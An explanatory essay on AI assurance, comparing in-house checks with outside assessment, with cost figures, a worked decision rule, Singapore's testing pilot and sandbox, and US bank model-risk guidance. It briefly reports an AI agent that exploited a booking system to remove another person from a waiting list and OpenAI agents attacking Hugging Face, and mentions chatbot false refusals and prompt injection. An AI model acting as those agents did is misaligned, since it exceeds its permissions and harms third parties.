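# Building Assurance into AI Applications, and When an Outside Assessment Is Worth Its Cost

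## What assurance is, who can provide it and what it costs

AI assurance means producing evidence that an AI system meets stated claims or requirements, and communicating that evidence to the people who rely on it. The claims can concern almost anything a buyer, a regulator or a member of the public might care about, such as whether a diagnostic system finds the tumours its maker says it will, or whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike. The term comes from accountancy and later spread to quality management and cyber security, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024).

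In embedded assurance, the developer's own staff do this work as they build and run the system. In external assessment, also called third-party assessment, a body independent of both the developer and the user tests, evaluates or audits the system. The two can coexist, so the practical question is when the outside assessment adds enough to justify its price. Banks, aircraft makers, medical regulators and company accountants faced that question before AI developers did.

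### The terms, applied to one tool

A hypothetical company of forty people sells a CV-screening tool. An employer uploads two thousand applications, the tool scores each one, and a recruiter reads only the top hundred. The employer is called the deployer because it uses the tool. The tool could fail by scoring good candidates too low to be read, or by scoring candidates from one group too low for reasons unrelated to the job.

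Testing is the narrowest activity. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines it as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. The company might run ten thousand old applications through the tool and measure how often its ranking agrees with that of experienced recruiters. Somebody would still have to decide whether that level of agreement is good enough.

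Evaluation is a looser term. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean the systematic assessment of a model's behaviour in context. Here, an evaluator would check whether the agreement rate is as high for nurses as for software engineers, and how a wrong score affects an applicant.

An audit compares evidence with criteria set beforehand and ends in a conclusion. The criteria might come from a law on selection rates for men and women, or from the company's own policy. The UK guide separates a bias audit, which examines a system's inputs and outputs for unfair bias, from a compliance audit, which reviews adherence to internal policies, regulations and law. The company could pass a compliance audit because its paperwork is in order, yet fail a bias audit because the system's scores are skewed.

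In certification, a third party issues a statement that the object being assessed meets the requirements. If a company issues the statement about its own tool, ISO/IEC calls it a "declaration". In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that the certifier is competent and impartial. Regulators also use conformity assessment, the procedure by which a developer shows that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold or used.

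Few people in AI keep to these meanings. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, complained that writers use auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming (adversarial probing), evaluation and assurance so interchangeably that the words risk losing their meaning. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing whole AI systems, found that most of the audits it covered had no external, independent auditor, and that over 66% were concepts or proposals. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" is a better name for a product team's checks on its own work. An employer who reads "independently audited" in a brochure therefore learns very little without also knowing who did the audit, which criteria they used and what access they had to the system.

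### Who counts as independent

The standard terms for assessors depend on their interest in the outcome. The company's own data scientists are the first party, and so is a consultant whom the company hires and controls, even if the consultant works for a separate firm. An employer that tries the tool on last year's applicants before buying it is a second party, because it has a user's interest. A laboratory that is independent of the company and has no use for the tool is a third party.

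Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, instead call an assessor second-party if it has a contract with the company, and third-party only if it has none. A laboratory that the company pays but does not control is therefore a third party under ISO/IEC's definitions and a second party under theirs. The disagreement is about more than terms, since a client can use a fee to put pressure on a checker. ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A laboratory hoping for next year's contract may be independent but not impartial. It makes more sense to treat independence as a matter of degree and to ask who pays the checker, who appoints it and who receives its report.

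Employers choose their hiring tools and live with the results, but UK evidence suggests that they may not check them. The *Industry temperature check* (2022), for which the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation interviewed and surveyed firms, found that recruitment organisations often bought their AI tools, had little expertise of their own, and might assume that the supplier had done the necessary checks. Many did not know that they might have to monitor the tools afterwards. The evidence is old and the recruitment sample was probably small, but if the pattern is at all common, the buyer's own (second-party) check is frequently missing, which leaves the developer or an outsider to provide assurance.

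### The case for checking from the inside

A company's engineers know things that an outside assessor won't learn in a week. They may know, for example, that most of the training data came from three customers, that one of the three hired almost nobody over fifty, and that a colleague switched off a filter in March to meet a deadline. Bogen identifies this privileged access as the main strength of assessments with low independence, because it allows a thorough examination and produces documents that others can scrutinise later. Reuel and colleagues compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 later sources, most written entirely by third parties. The third parties covered bias, harmful content and differences in performance more broadly and rigorously, but only developers could report with authority on where the data came from, who moderated the content, what the model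 cost and what infrastructure it ran on.

Insiders can also find problems earlier. An engineer who notices while assembling the data that it lacks people over fifty can collect more. If an outsider notices a year after launch, the company has to retrain the tool and warn its customers, and some applicants have already lost jobs they should have had. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) likewise argues that external audits after deployment find problems late, which delays the remedy while the harm spreads.

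The system may also change after the assessor leaves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) favour outside audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*, but they concede that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. In an entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a vendor argues that annual audits of hiring software are too slow because even minor updates can introduce bias. The vendor is promoting continuous auditing with a third-party audit trail, so its argument supports frequent checks rather than in-house ones. Still, a system's developers can usually test every new version most cheaply.

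An internal check also protects confidentiality, because the scoring method, the training data and several thousand people's CVs stay within the company. Confidentiality is a common reason for clients to withhold information that assessors need, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Clients can also expose more of their systems than the job requires.

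The weakness of embedded assurance is its incentives, since an engineer who finds a serious fault a week before launch has to report it to somebody who wants the launch to go ahead. Reuel and colleagues found that developers' own reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and that reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. In interviews, developers indicated that they gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped adoption or compliance. These findings cover only what companies publish, and a company may test far more than that, but an employer cannot rely on tests it never sees. Verma and colleagues attribute the poor reputation of internal audits partly to this lack of disclosure and partly to every organisation running them differently.

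### The case for bringing in outsiders

An outside assessor's salary does not depend on the launch date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) rests much of its case for third-party evaluation on this commercial and contractual independence from the developer. It also argues that outside assessors bring diversity, because developers tend to come from particular places and groups, often very different from those their systems harm most. In the CV example, the company's engineers will test for the failures they have thought of, while someone who has worked in disability law will think to test an applicant with a two-year gap for cancer treatment. A forty-person company may also lack a statistician who knows how to test for discrimination, in which case the outsider supplies that skill.

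Credibility is a separate benefit and may be commercially more important. An employer cannot inspect the tool's code and has good reason to discount the seller's praise of it. The UK roadmap notes that, to the public, who does the assurance matters as much as the process. Many of the firms that spoke to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation preferred third-party tools and services because they were impartial, but worried about how consistent and robust the third parties were. The Centre also heard a strongly held view that assurance gives a company a competitive edge.

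Much of the argument for external assessment is about assessors who have unrestricted access, enough time, deep skill and no need to please anyone, and such assessors are scarce.

- **Access.** Developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and researchers who probe without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recounts from earlier research.
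- **Time.** Some testers of the most capable models told reporters for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they now get days before a release where they used to get weeks. Often they share one rate-limited connection with other testing groups. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, pointed out that the companies grant access voluntarily: "As a result, you have to stay on their good side."
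- **Money.** Many assessors are small organisations, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes them as vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies whose products they assess.
- **Skill.** The UK roadmap counts over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, yet its authors could not establish the quality of what those companies sell. Certificates of competence exist, but none comes from an organisation with accreditation from UKAS, the national accreditation service. Providers report trouble finding staff who combine machine learning, law and governance.

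Even fewer outside assessors are available for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, described the field as nascent, with few organisations in it.

Official advice has mostly been to use both internal and independent evaluation. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked for public comments on AI accountability and reported on them in March 2024. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) recommended a mix, adding that independent evaluation may be necessary for the riskiest systems. It also treated internal assessments as one of the main things outsiders should verify. That division of labour seems right because an assessor who receives good internal records can spend the fee on the hard questions. But three advocacy groups,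 Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, argued that frameworks based mainly on audits, especially by the company itself or its contractors, tend in practice to strengthen the largest firms, overburden small ones and undercut regulators.

### What an outside assessment costs

Commenters to the NTIA also disagreed about price, as NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) records. The US Chamber of Commerce's Technology Engagement Center estimated the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The Certification Working Group called the costs modest compared with the overall cost of development, and small compared with the technology's impact. A third commenter, Protofect, thought that costs varied widely with the size of the company, the complexity of its data and the importance of AI to the product, and that tiers of auditing could lower them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,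 said the money goes to technical, legal and standards expertise, people who understand the social setting, creating and labelling data, and computing.

Critics of mandatory audits objected to more than the price. HRPA opposed requiring third-party audits in employment for the time being because there were no mature, accepted standards for judging bias in AI systems. BSA, a software trade group, preferred mandatory impact assessments to outside audits. The NTIA acknowledged the arguments and concluded that costs were manageable. It relayed several proposed remedies, including a shared board to develop audit standards, so that each sector need not pay for its own, and technical arrangements that let an auditor ask specific questions without obtaining all the underlying data.

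The Chamber and the Certification Working Group could both have been right. A $300,000 bill is trivial to a company that spends hundreds of millions on training a model, but it could put the seller of a CV-screening tool out of business. "An audit" can also mean anything from one statistical calculation to months of expert work, and prices from 2025 and 2026 show how much this affects the cost.

The bias audit that New York City requires for automated hiring tools is at the bottom of the price range. AI AuditsUSA's *Transparent flat-fee pricing* lists one at $1,950 per tool per year. According to the AI AuditsUSA guide to costs, most firms publish no price, and the law requires a new audit every year and after any significant change to the tool. The $1,950 figure is one seller's asking price for a narrow legal product, so it is weak evidence of what a thorough examination would cost.

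Certification against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, costs more. ISMS.online, a vendor in that market, puts the whole process in the UK at £8,000 to £15,000 for an organisation of up to 50 people and £30,000 to £50,000 or more for one above 250, excluding ongoing surveillance. Elevate Consult reports that the first-year audits alone cost $20,000 to $40,000 at the certifier Schellman and roughly $25,000 to $50,000 at its rivals BSI and DNV. Certification does not measure whether a particular CV-screening tool ranks people fairly. AWS Marketplace lists a fixed-fee audit of a single AI application that handles insurance claims at $25,000, $40,000 or $60,000, plus $10,000 for each further line of business or jurisdiction.

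Assurance for frontier developers is on a much larger scale. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would examine model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and would include staff interviews. Computing alone can be expensive. According to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied free.

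So for the maker of a CV-screening tool, the Chamber's figure looks about ten times too high, at least for the kinds of check now on sale. For a frontier developer it looks plausible, given what METR's one investigation used in computing alone. Fees also leave out the client's staff time and any delay to the product. The UK roadmap cites cyber security as a warning, because Common Criteria certification took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out over the cost. Researchers have measured the cost of outside attestation for company accounts, but published prices for AI assurance are mostly sellers' quotes.

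### A rule for deciding, with invented numbers

A simple inequality shows how these considerations fit together. An external assessment pays when

p × d × a × L + B > C

Here p is the chance that the system has a residual fault, a serious fault still present after the developer's own checks. If it does, d is the chance that the assessor finds the fault, and a is the chance that the developer then fixes it in time. L is the loss that the fix avoids, B is the value of the added trust, such as extra sales, and C is the full cost in fees, delay and staff time. The formula multiplies p, d and a because the assessment prevents the loss only if there is a fault, the assessor finds it and the developer fixes it in time.

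Most of the arguments above concern one of these variables. Good embedded assurance lowers p. Poor access and short testing windows lower d, and an assessment that comes after launch lowers a. The value of d also depends on how much the assessor's methods differ from the developer's. The fault has, by definition, already survived the company's own tests, so an outsider who repeats them will find almost nothing, however skilled and honest.

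All the figures below are illustrations, and none is an estimate for a real product.

| Case | p | d | a | L | B | C | Gain | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CV-screening tool | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.8 | £500,000 | £10,000 | £30,000 | £18,000 | No |
| Hospital tool, all losses | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | £5 million | £0 | £60,000 | £160,000 | Yes |
| Hospital tool, developer's fifth | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | £1 million | £0 | £60,000 | £32,000 | No |
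| Small tool, with a standard | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.8 | £500,000 | £10,000 | £12,000 | £13,200 | Barely |

For the small tool, the three probabilities multiply to 0.016, so the assessment has a 1.6% chance of preventing a £500,000 loss, which is worth £8,000. Trust adds £10,000, bringing the total to £18,000, well below the £30,000 cost. Even with a perfect detector (d = 1), the total would only reach £30,000 and the company would break even. With the original assessor, p would have to reach 12.5% for the company to break even. However, the company estimates p itself, and companies with poor internal checks are the most likely to guess too low.

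In a hospital tool that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first, the fault is more likely and the loss ten times larger. The assessment is worth £160,000 and costs £60,000, so society should want it. But if the developer bears only a fifth of the loss, and patients, their families and the hospital bear the rest, the developer gains only £32,000 from the assessment. A developer looking only at its own accounts would decline, because it would have to bear 37.5% of the loss just to break even.

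This gap between private and social benefit is the main economic argument against leaving the decision to developers. Liability law can raise the developer's share of L, buyers who insist on an assessment can raise B, and regulation can require an assessment. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* also identifies regulation, liability and market expectations as the drivers of demand, and finds that current demand does not reflect the value of independent assurance. It predicts that insurance will eventually help, though mainly with legal liability risks.

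Raising B alone can backfire if customers cannot tell a good assessor from a bad one. A developer can then get all of B from the cheapest presentable certificate, and d no longer affects its decision. One commenter told the NTIA that market incentives, if they have any effect, probably favour lax audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system of third-party assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

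The inequality leaves out three effects. A team that expects an outside examination may well build more carefully, which would lower p in advance. The examination can also raise false alarms, and a recruiter may stop paying attention because the tool has a certificate.

Standards change several of the variables at once. The UK government's guide says they matter because "without standards we have advice, not assurance", and in the EU some also carry legal weight. Suppose a standards body publishes a sound method for testing hiring tools for bias. The assessor no longer has to devise a method for each client, so the small tool's C falls from £30,000 to £12,000. But the company's engineers can use the same method to catch more faults themselves, so p falls from 0.05 to 0.02, and finding faults is now worth only £3,200. With the £10,000 of trust, the gain is £13,200, which is £1,200 more than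 the cost. If p had stayed at 0.05, the margin would have been £6,000. Standards therefore make outside checks cheaper, but they also remove part of the reason to hire an outsider by improving the company's own checks.

Some of the practitioners whom Groves and colleagues interviewed thought that standards also narrow assurance in practice and limit its results. If an assessor working through a list of clauses found only a fifth of residual faults, instead of the two-fifths that a less constrained assessor would find, the gain would drop to £11,600 and the assessment would no longer be worth its cost.

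## Singapore's trials of outside testing for AI applications

In February 2025 Singapore's media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired organisations that had deployed generative AI with outside specialist testing firms. Seventeen organisations each offered an application for testing, and 16 testing firms took part, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). About half of the 33 came from Singapore and the rest from eight other jurisdictions, including France, Germany, the UK and the US. They represented ten industries, including banking, healthcare and technology. The tests took place between March and May.

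To qualify, each application had to use a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, and had to be in use or being prepared for use. The tester had to be a separate organisation from the builder and the deployer, and had to test the application itself, not only the underlying model or the company's paperwork. Nine of the applications were in full use, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve served the organisation's own staff, and twelve had a person checking or acting on the output.

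The pilot is good evidence of how outside testing works and how much effort it takes. But the organisers did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot cannot show how many faults the testers found or how many of those the deployers then fixed.

### What the testers measured

Each deployer chose the risks that worried it most. Inaccuracy was a concern for 15 of the 17 applications, while unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use were concerns for nine each. The testers then had to define a countable measure for each risk.

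| Deployer | Application | Tester | Risk | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND Interview | Screening of job candidates | Fairly | Unfair bias | Impact ratios by sex, by race and by both together |
| Standard Chartered | Draft emails to wealth-management clients | PwC | Inaccurate or unstable drafts | Rate of invented or contradictory statements; similarity of drafts from the same inputs |
| Changi Airport | Chatbot for visitors | Guardrails AI, PRISM Eval | False refusals | Share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered |
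| Tookitaki | Anti-money-laundering assistant | Resaro | Inaccuracy | Whether amounts, dates, names and key instructions were present and correct |
| Synapxe | Health chatbot | AIDX | Unsafe content | Points for blocking requests outside its policy |

Of the products in the pilot, MIND Interview's is the most similar to the CV-screening tool in the earlier example. An impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. MIND Interview's product and Tookitaki's assistant need different measures, because an impact ratio would be meaningless for the assistant and a count of correct dates would be of little use for MIND Interview.

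Thirteen of the 17 pairs struggled to find or make suitable test data. Some used historical records. Verify AI had an LLM write questions from the document that a road-safety chatbot was supposed to use. Guardrails AI invented types of airport visitor and generated many prompts for them.

Marking the answers was also hard, because many were free text. Testers used human reviewers on 13 of the applications and "LLM judges" on 14, or the reverse (the report's text and table disagree). An LLM judge is a second model prompted to check whether an answer meets a requirement. It is fast and doesn't tire, but it can be wrong without anyone noticing, so most testers compared its marks with those of human experts. Leigh Bates of PwC warned that a judge from the same model family as the application might be biased, although PwC had not seen this happen.

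### Why a test of the model is not enough

To make an LLM application, the builder gives a model standing instructions, often adds a search step that fetches documents, filters the inputs and outputs, and connects everything with ordinary code. A fault in any of these can spoil the answer.

Suppose a bank's internal question-and-answer bot finds the right policy document 90% of the time. With that document, the model answers correctly 95% of the time, but a filter then wrongly blocks 2% of the correct answers. If the bot never answers correctly without the document, staff receive a correct answer about 84% of the time (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98). These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any chain of parts. Testing the model alone could at best measure the 95%, and probably not even that, because no public benchmark contains the bank's policies.

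The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* makes the same argument about leaderboards, that a high-scoring model may still fail once a builder combines it with specialist data, retrieval, safeguards or conversations of several turns. An application can also do better than its model, because a good filter may stop harmful text that the model alone would have produced. But an overcautious filter may refuse to answer a traveller's ordinary question, which is why Changi Airport wanted a count of false refusals.

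The standard of success depends on the application too. An invented detail that is a nuisance on a staff helpdesk may be dangerous in a clinic. So the pilot's testers made little use of off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for unsafe content. General benchmarks had limits even for those checks. Fourtitude, which makes a customer-service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies and utilities, worried about offending religious, cultural and racial sensitivities in Malaysia, so AIDX built attacks specific to the country.

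### A hospital's report summariser, step by step

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, built an application that reads a patient's colonoscopy report and the laboratory's report on the tissue. It extracts the main facts and recommends follow-up according to US guidelines. The application ran a fine-tuned version of the Claude model on PAIR, a platform from a government team. The hospital hoped eventually to use it at scale without a person checking every summary. The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how SoftServe, a digital consultancy, tested the application.

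**Choosing the risks.** The hospital named two risks. The summary might contain wrong facts, or the recommendation might depart from the guidelines, which could harm patients and expose the hospital to legal claims. The hospital already scored summaries with a popular open-source metric but did not know whether the scores matched a specialist's judgment. A general metric may give every fact equal weight, even though a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless.

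The hospital prepared about 100 anonymised historical reports as test data, and its specialists recorded the correct facts and recommendation for each. Nobody found a feasible way to generate realistic artificial reports within the pilot.

The application normally produced only a paragraph of text. The hospital changed the application's prompt so that it also listed eight key facts in a fixed format, which let SoftServe check the work in stages. SoftServe compared the extracted facts, and separately the final recommendations, with those of the specialists. It also checked for contradictions, such as reporting a size for the largest adenoma (a type of polyp) when the application had found none. Finally, it wrote the guidelines out as code to check whether each recommendation followed from the extracted facts.

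The facts and rules were specific enough that ordinary Python scripts could do the marking without an LLM judge, but the scripts depended on an answer key that only specialists could write.

The accuracy figures are confidential, but the published lessons show why the inside tests mattered. The application sometimes made the right recommendation from wrong facts. For example, if either one large polyp or a high number of small ones is enough to call a patient back early, an application that miscounts the polyps but measures the large one correctly will still recommend the right interval. It will fail on a patient with many small polyps and no large one. Testing only the final output would miss the error in the first case and give no warning of the failure in the second.

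SoftServe also found that extracting the facts one at a time appeared significantly more accurate than asking for all eight at once, which gave the hospital a specific change to try. The test scripts also needed debugging because they had left out some unusual cases. A planned check of the specialists' answer key for contradictions was not done during the pilot.

The hospital supplied the records, the answer key and the change to the prompt, and it developed the evaluation together with SoftServe. By the usual tests of independence, this was a weak external assessment. SoftServe contributed a different method from the one the hospital had been using. A good engineer on the hospital's staff could have proposed it, but apparently nobody had.

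### What a few weeks of testing can find

The hospital's test took the two teams about 30 hours. Many of the other tests took 50 to 100 hours in total, spread over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds. The AI Verify Foundation reports no fees, and says only that computing costs do not appear to have been significant. At an assumed £100 an hour, 50 to 100 hours of labour, including that of the deployer's own staff, would cost £5,000 to £10,000. That is well below the £30,000 in the earlier example, but it is probably closer to a minimum than to a normal price, because the participants had little time left to run tests after deciding what to test.

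Most testers used a few hundred test cases. If 1% of an application's answers contain a certain fault, 300 representative cases have a 95% chance of exposing it. If the fault affects 0.1% of answers, the chance falls to 26%. The hospital's 100 reports had only a 63% chance of revealing an error that occurs in 1% of reports. Its case study suggests that 1,000 would be needed to estimate real-world accuracy.

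Rare faults need far more test cases. To be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, testers need about 92,000 randomly chosen prompts. In a guest article in the main report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI puts the number at about 10,000, but that many would catch the failure only 63% of the time. Mohiuddin rightly concludes that brute force won't work, and the corrected figure strengthens that conclusion. Testers can do better by aiming at likely weak points, as red-teamers do. PRISM Eval and Verify AI also automated their work enough to run tens or even hundreds of thousands of cases.

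Outside testers had some difficulties that an in-house team would mostly avoid. Confidentiality, privacy or security restrictions hindered testing in five cases, and testers had trouble connecting to the application in five. Four applications did not record enough of their intermediate steps. Ten testers had their own testing platforms, which were hard to install inside a client's network in the time available. But the most common problem, the lack of test data, would have affected an in-house team just as much, as would the shortage of specialists' time.

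### A kit that builders can use themselves

IMDA turned the lessons into written guidance. A draft in May 2025 covered four risks: invented answers, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. After consulting more than 60 companies, IMDA published version 1.0 as the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which added bias in decisions. The kit is voluntary and written for developers and in-house testing teams as well as outside testers.

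It has three steps. The team picks the relevant risks and sets a passing threshold for each, runs the tests, and compares the results with the thresholds. Testing starts with the finished application's output and moves to its components, particularly when the output is poor, much as SoftServe did at the hospital. To test for bias, the makers of the CV-screening tool would compare its decisions on men and women, then change one attribute of a CV and resubmit it to see whether the decision changes. IMDA is also adding the recommended methods to Moonshot, the foundation's free testing software.

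A small company could do much of this without hiring anyone. In terms of the earlier decision rule, using the kit makes an outside test cheaper but leaves fewer faults to find.

The weak point is the pass threshold, which each organisation sets for itself. IMDA says that no universal baseline can apply to all applications, since a diagnostic tool needs more accuracy than a customer helpline. That is reasonable, but it lets a team close to its launch date follow every step and still choose a threshold that its product already meets. IMDA also offers no ready-made benchmark for bias or data leakage, because both depend too heavily on the setting. An outside tester can challenge a lenient threshold, but this only helps if the client listens.

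### Why organisations still pay for outside help

One reason to use outside testers is their skill. In the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS said that running tests and computing numbers was the easy part, and that knowing which tests to run and how to interpret them was hard. People who can do this are scarce, and the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes the supply of specialist testing services as nascent. A hospital or an airport that tests a new application once or twice a year may not be able to justify a permanent team, even if it could recruit one.

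Buyers also need a way to check suppliers' claims. Organisations often rely on a vendor's benchmark scores and demonstrations, which do not reliably predict performance in real conditions, according to a report by the testing firm Resaro and Partnership on AI, described in Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance*. Resaro sells testing, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but the claim is consistent with the evidence above about models and applications. Five of the pilot's 17 deployers were themselves suppliers of products for business clients, so an outside test was partly sales material for them.

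The problem is worse when the buyer can't see the code. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* that ST Engineering, a Singapore defence and engineering group, plans to open a centre in 2027 to check the software in drones, humanoid robots and robotaxis. The centre would add an external check to the manufacturer's own, and ST Engineering says it can look for weaknesses in finished software without the source code.

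### The sandbox and the proposed standard

In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. According to MLex's *Singapore announces global AI-assurance sandbox* (2025), the scheme was open to sector regulators and newly covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and the risks of data leaks and prompt injection (malicious instructions slipped into the application's input). The organisers introduce deployers to testers, and each deployer chooses a partner through commercial discussions. The pair then has three months to finish the tests and write a case study for publication.

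By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The latest group had 13, so the total seems to include the pilot's 17, and growth has been modest. Three of the pilot's deployers, Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude and the technology company NCS, returned for a second round, each with a different tester. They presumably found the first round useful, though they may also have liked the publicity. The client still chooses the tester, and both benefit from a flattering case study.

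Participants in the pilot had asked for standards that would lead two testers to the same conclusion about the same system. It is not known whether two testers would agree today. Changi Airport used two firms, but PRISM Eval attacked the chatbot while Guardrails AI simulated ordinary visitors, so their results could not be compared. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red-teaming for generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* explains that the standard builds on the kit and is meant to make results reproducible and comparable. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* gives its designation as "AWI TS", which means an approved project to write a technical specification, so testers do not yet have a finished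 text to work to.

Agents have made it more important to test inside the application. Only three of the pilot's applications used an LLM to direct an agent's steps. In October 2026 IMDA launched a separate kit for agents, on the same day that the foundation accredited its first five testing firms, all of which had taken part in the pilot. The new kit covers the tools an agent uses, the information it reads, the decisions it makes along the way and whether it stays within its permissions. Chee recounts a case from Australia in which an agent told to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the agent got a place would have missed the fault.

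### Asking the staff

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes an assessment that could show that an application should not have been built, which none of these tests can do. An outside assessor interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people who use the system, covering each stage from the original idea to monitoring after launch. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents, and grades the process and its results on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report has its own four grades, and the lowest is for cases where the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

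The researchers tried the framework on two systems. One tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already withdrawn it. The other, still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed four people involved with the first system and seven involved with the second. They also gave six experts in assurance, auditing or governance a ten-minute presentation of the framework and asked for their opinions.

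At the private firm, managers had pushed the project forward because the business wanted to show it was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the idea was technically feasible. One system's builders had not properly consulted its intended users, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model's recommendations later affected people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that system, and knowledge was lost when people left.

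These are serious faults that no number of test prompts would have exposed. The assessors' evidence came from staff, whose knowledge the organisations had failed to collect or act on. An internal reviewer could have asked the same questions, although an employee may find it easier to tell an outsider that the boss's project was a mistake.

The study shows that the interviews are practical and can reveal real problems. It can't show how often they would do so, or whether they work better than an internal review, because there was no comparison group. Even if the method worked on only 22% of systems, it would succeed on two out of two about one time in twenty. The researchers were also testing their own framework, which they revised between the first system and the second. Part of their funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance. They did not examine either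 system's data, recorded performance or documentation. On a strict reading of their own scale, both assessments arguably deserved the grade for inadequate access.

Kim and colleagues conclude that if money is short, an outside assessment may be most valuable before much of the application exists. In Singapore, 16 of the 17 applications already had users when testing began. An early assessment is also harder to sell, since there is no product yet to reassure customers about. One of the six experts, a lawyer at a large car maker, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams usually know the business and the system better. Singapore found 17 willing organisations, but none of them had to disclose its test results.

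## Banks that check their own models

Many people in banking would agree with the car maker's lawyer who thought internal teams knew the business better than any assessor. A large bank uses statistical models to decide who gets a loan and which card payments to block, and to estimate how much its traders could lose. The bank's own employees do most of the checking, but they usually check models that their colleagues built, and government examiners can inspect their work.

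*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7, describes how US banks should check their own models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance. They replaced it in April 2026, but it remains the fullest official account of the subject.

### Effective challenge

The 2011 guidance defines model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. A coding error or bad data can make a model wrong. A sound model can also fail at a job it was not built for, such as when a bank uses a credit score developed for homeowners to lend to students.

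The guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator (the person who checks the model) whose bonus rises with the volume of lending has the wrong incentive, and one who can't follow the mathematics isn't competent to object. The outside testers in Singapore lacked influence because their clients could ignore the results.

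The Federal Reserve and OCC said that validators should generally have no responsibility for building or using the model and no stake in whether it passed. But they allowed developers to do some of the validation, provided an independent party reviewed it critically and did further work. They wanted to judge independence by actions and outcomes, such as whether the bank had changed models after validation. They were wary of relying on a model's users as critics, because users rarely challenge a result that favours them. For example, a trading desk that would complain about a model overstating its risk may keep quiet about one that understates it.

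A bank could also hire outside validators. The regulators told it to weigh the knowledge and challenge outsiders would add against their fee and the time they would need to learn the bank's data and systems. Someone at the bank still had to be able to understand and evaluate their results.

### The 2026 replacement and the British version

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on 17 April, keeps effective challenge but loosens much of the earlier guidance around it. Non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices. The agencies expect the guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They dropped the annual review of every model, and they accept that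 a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is finished. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models and the model-risk booklet in its examiners' handbook.

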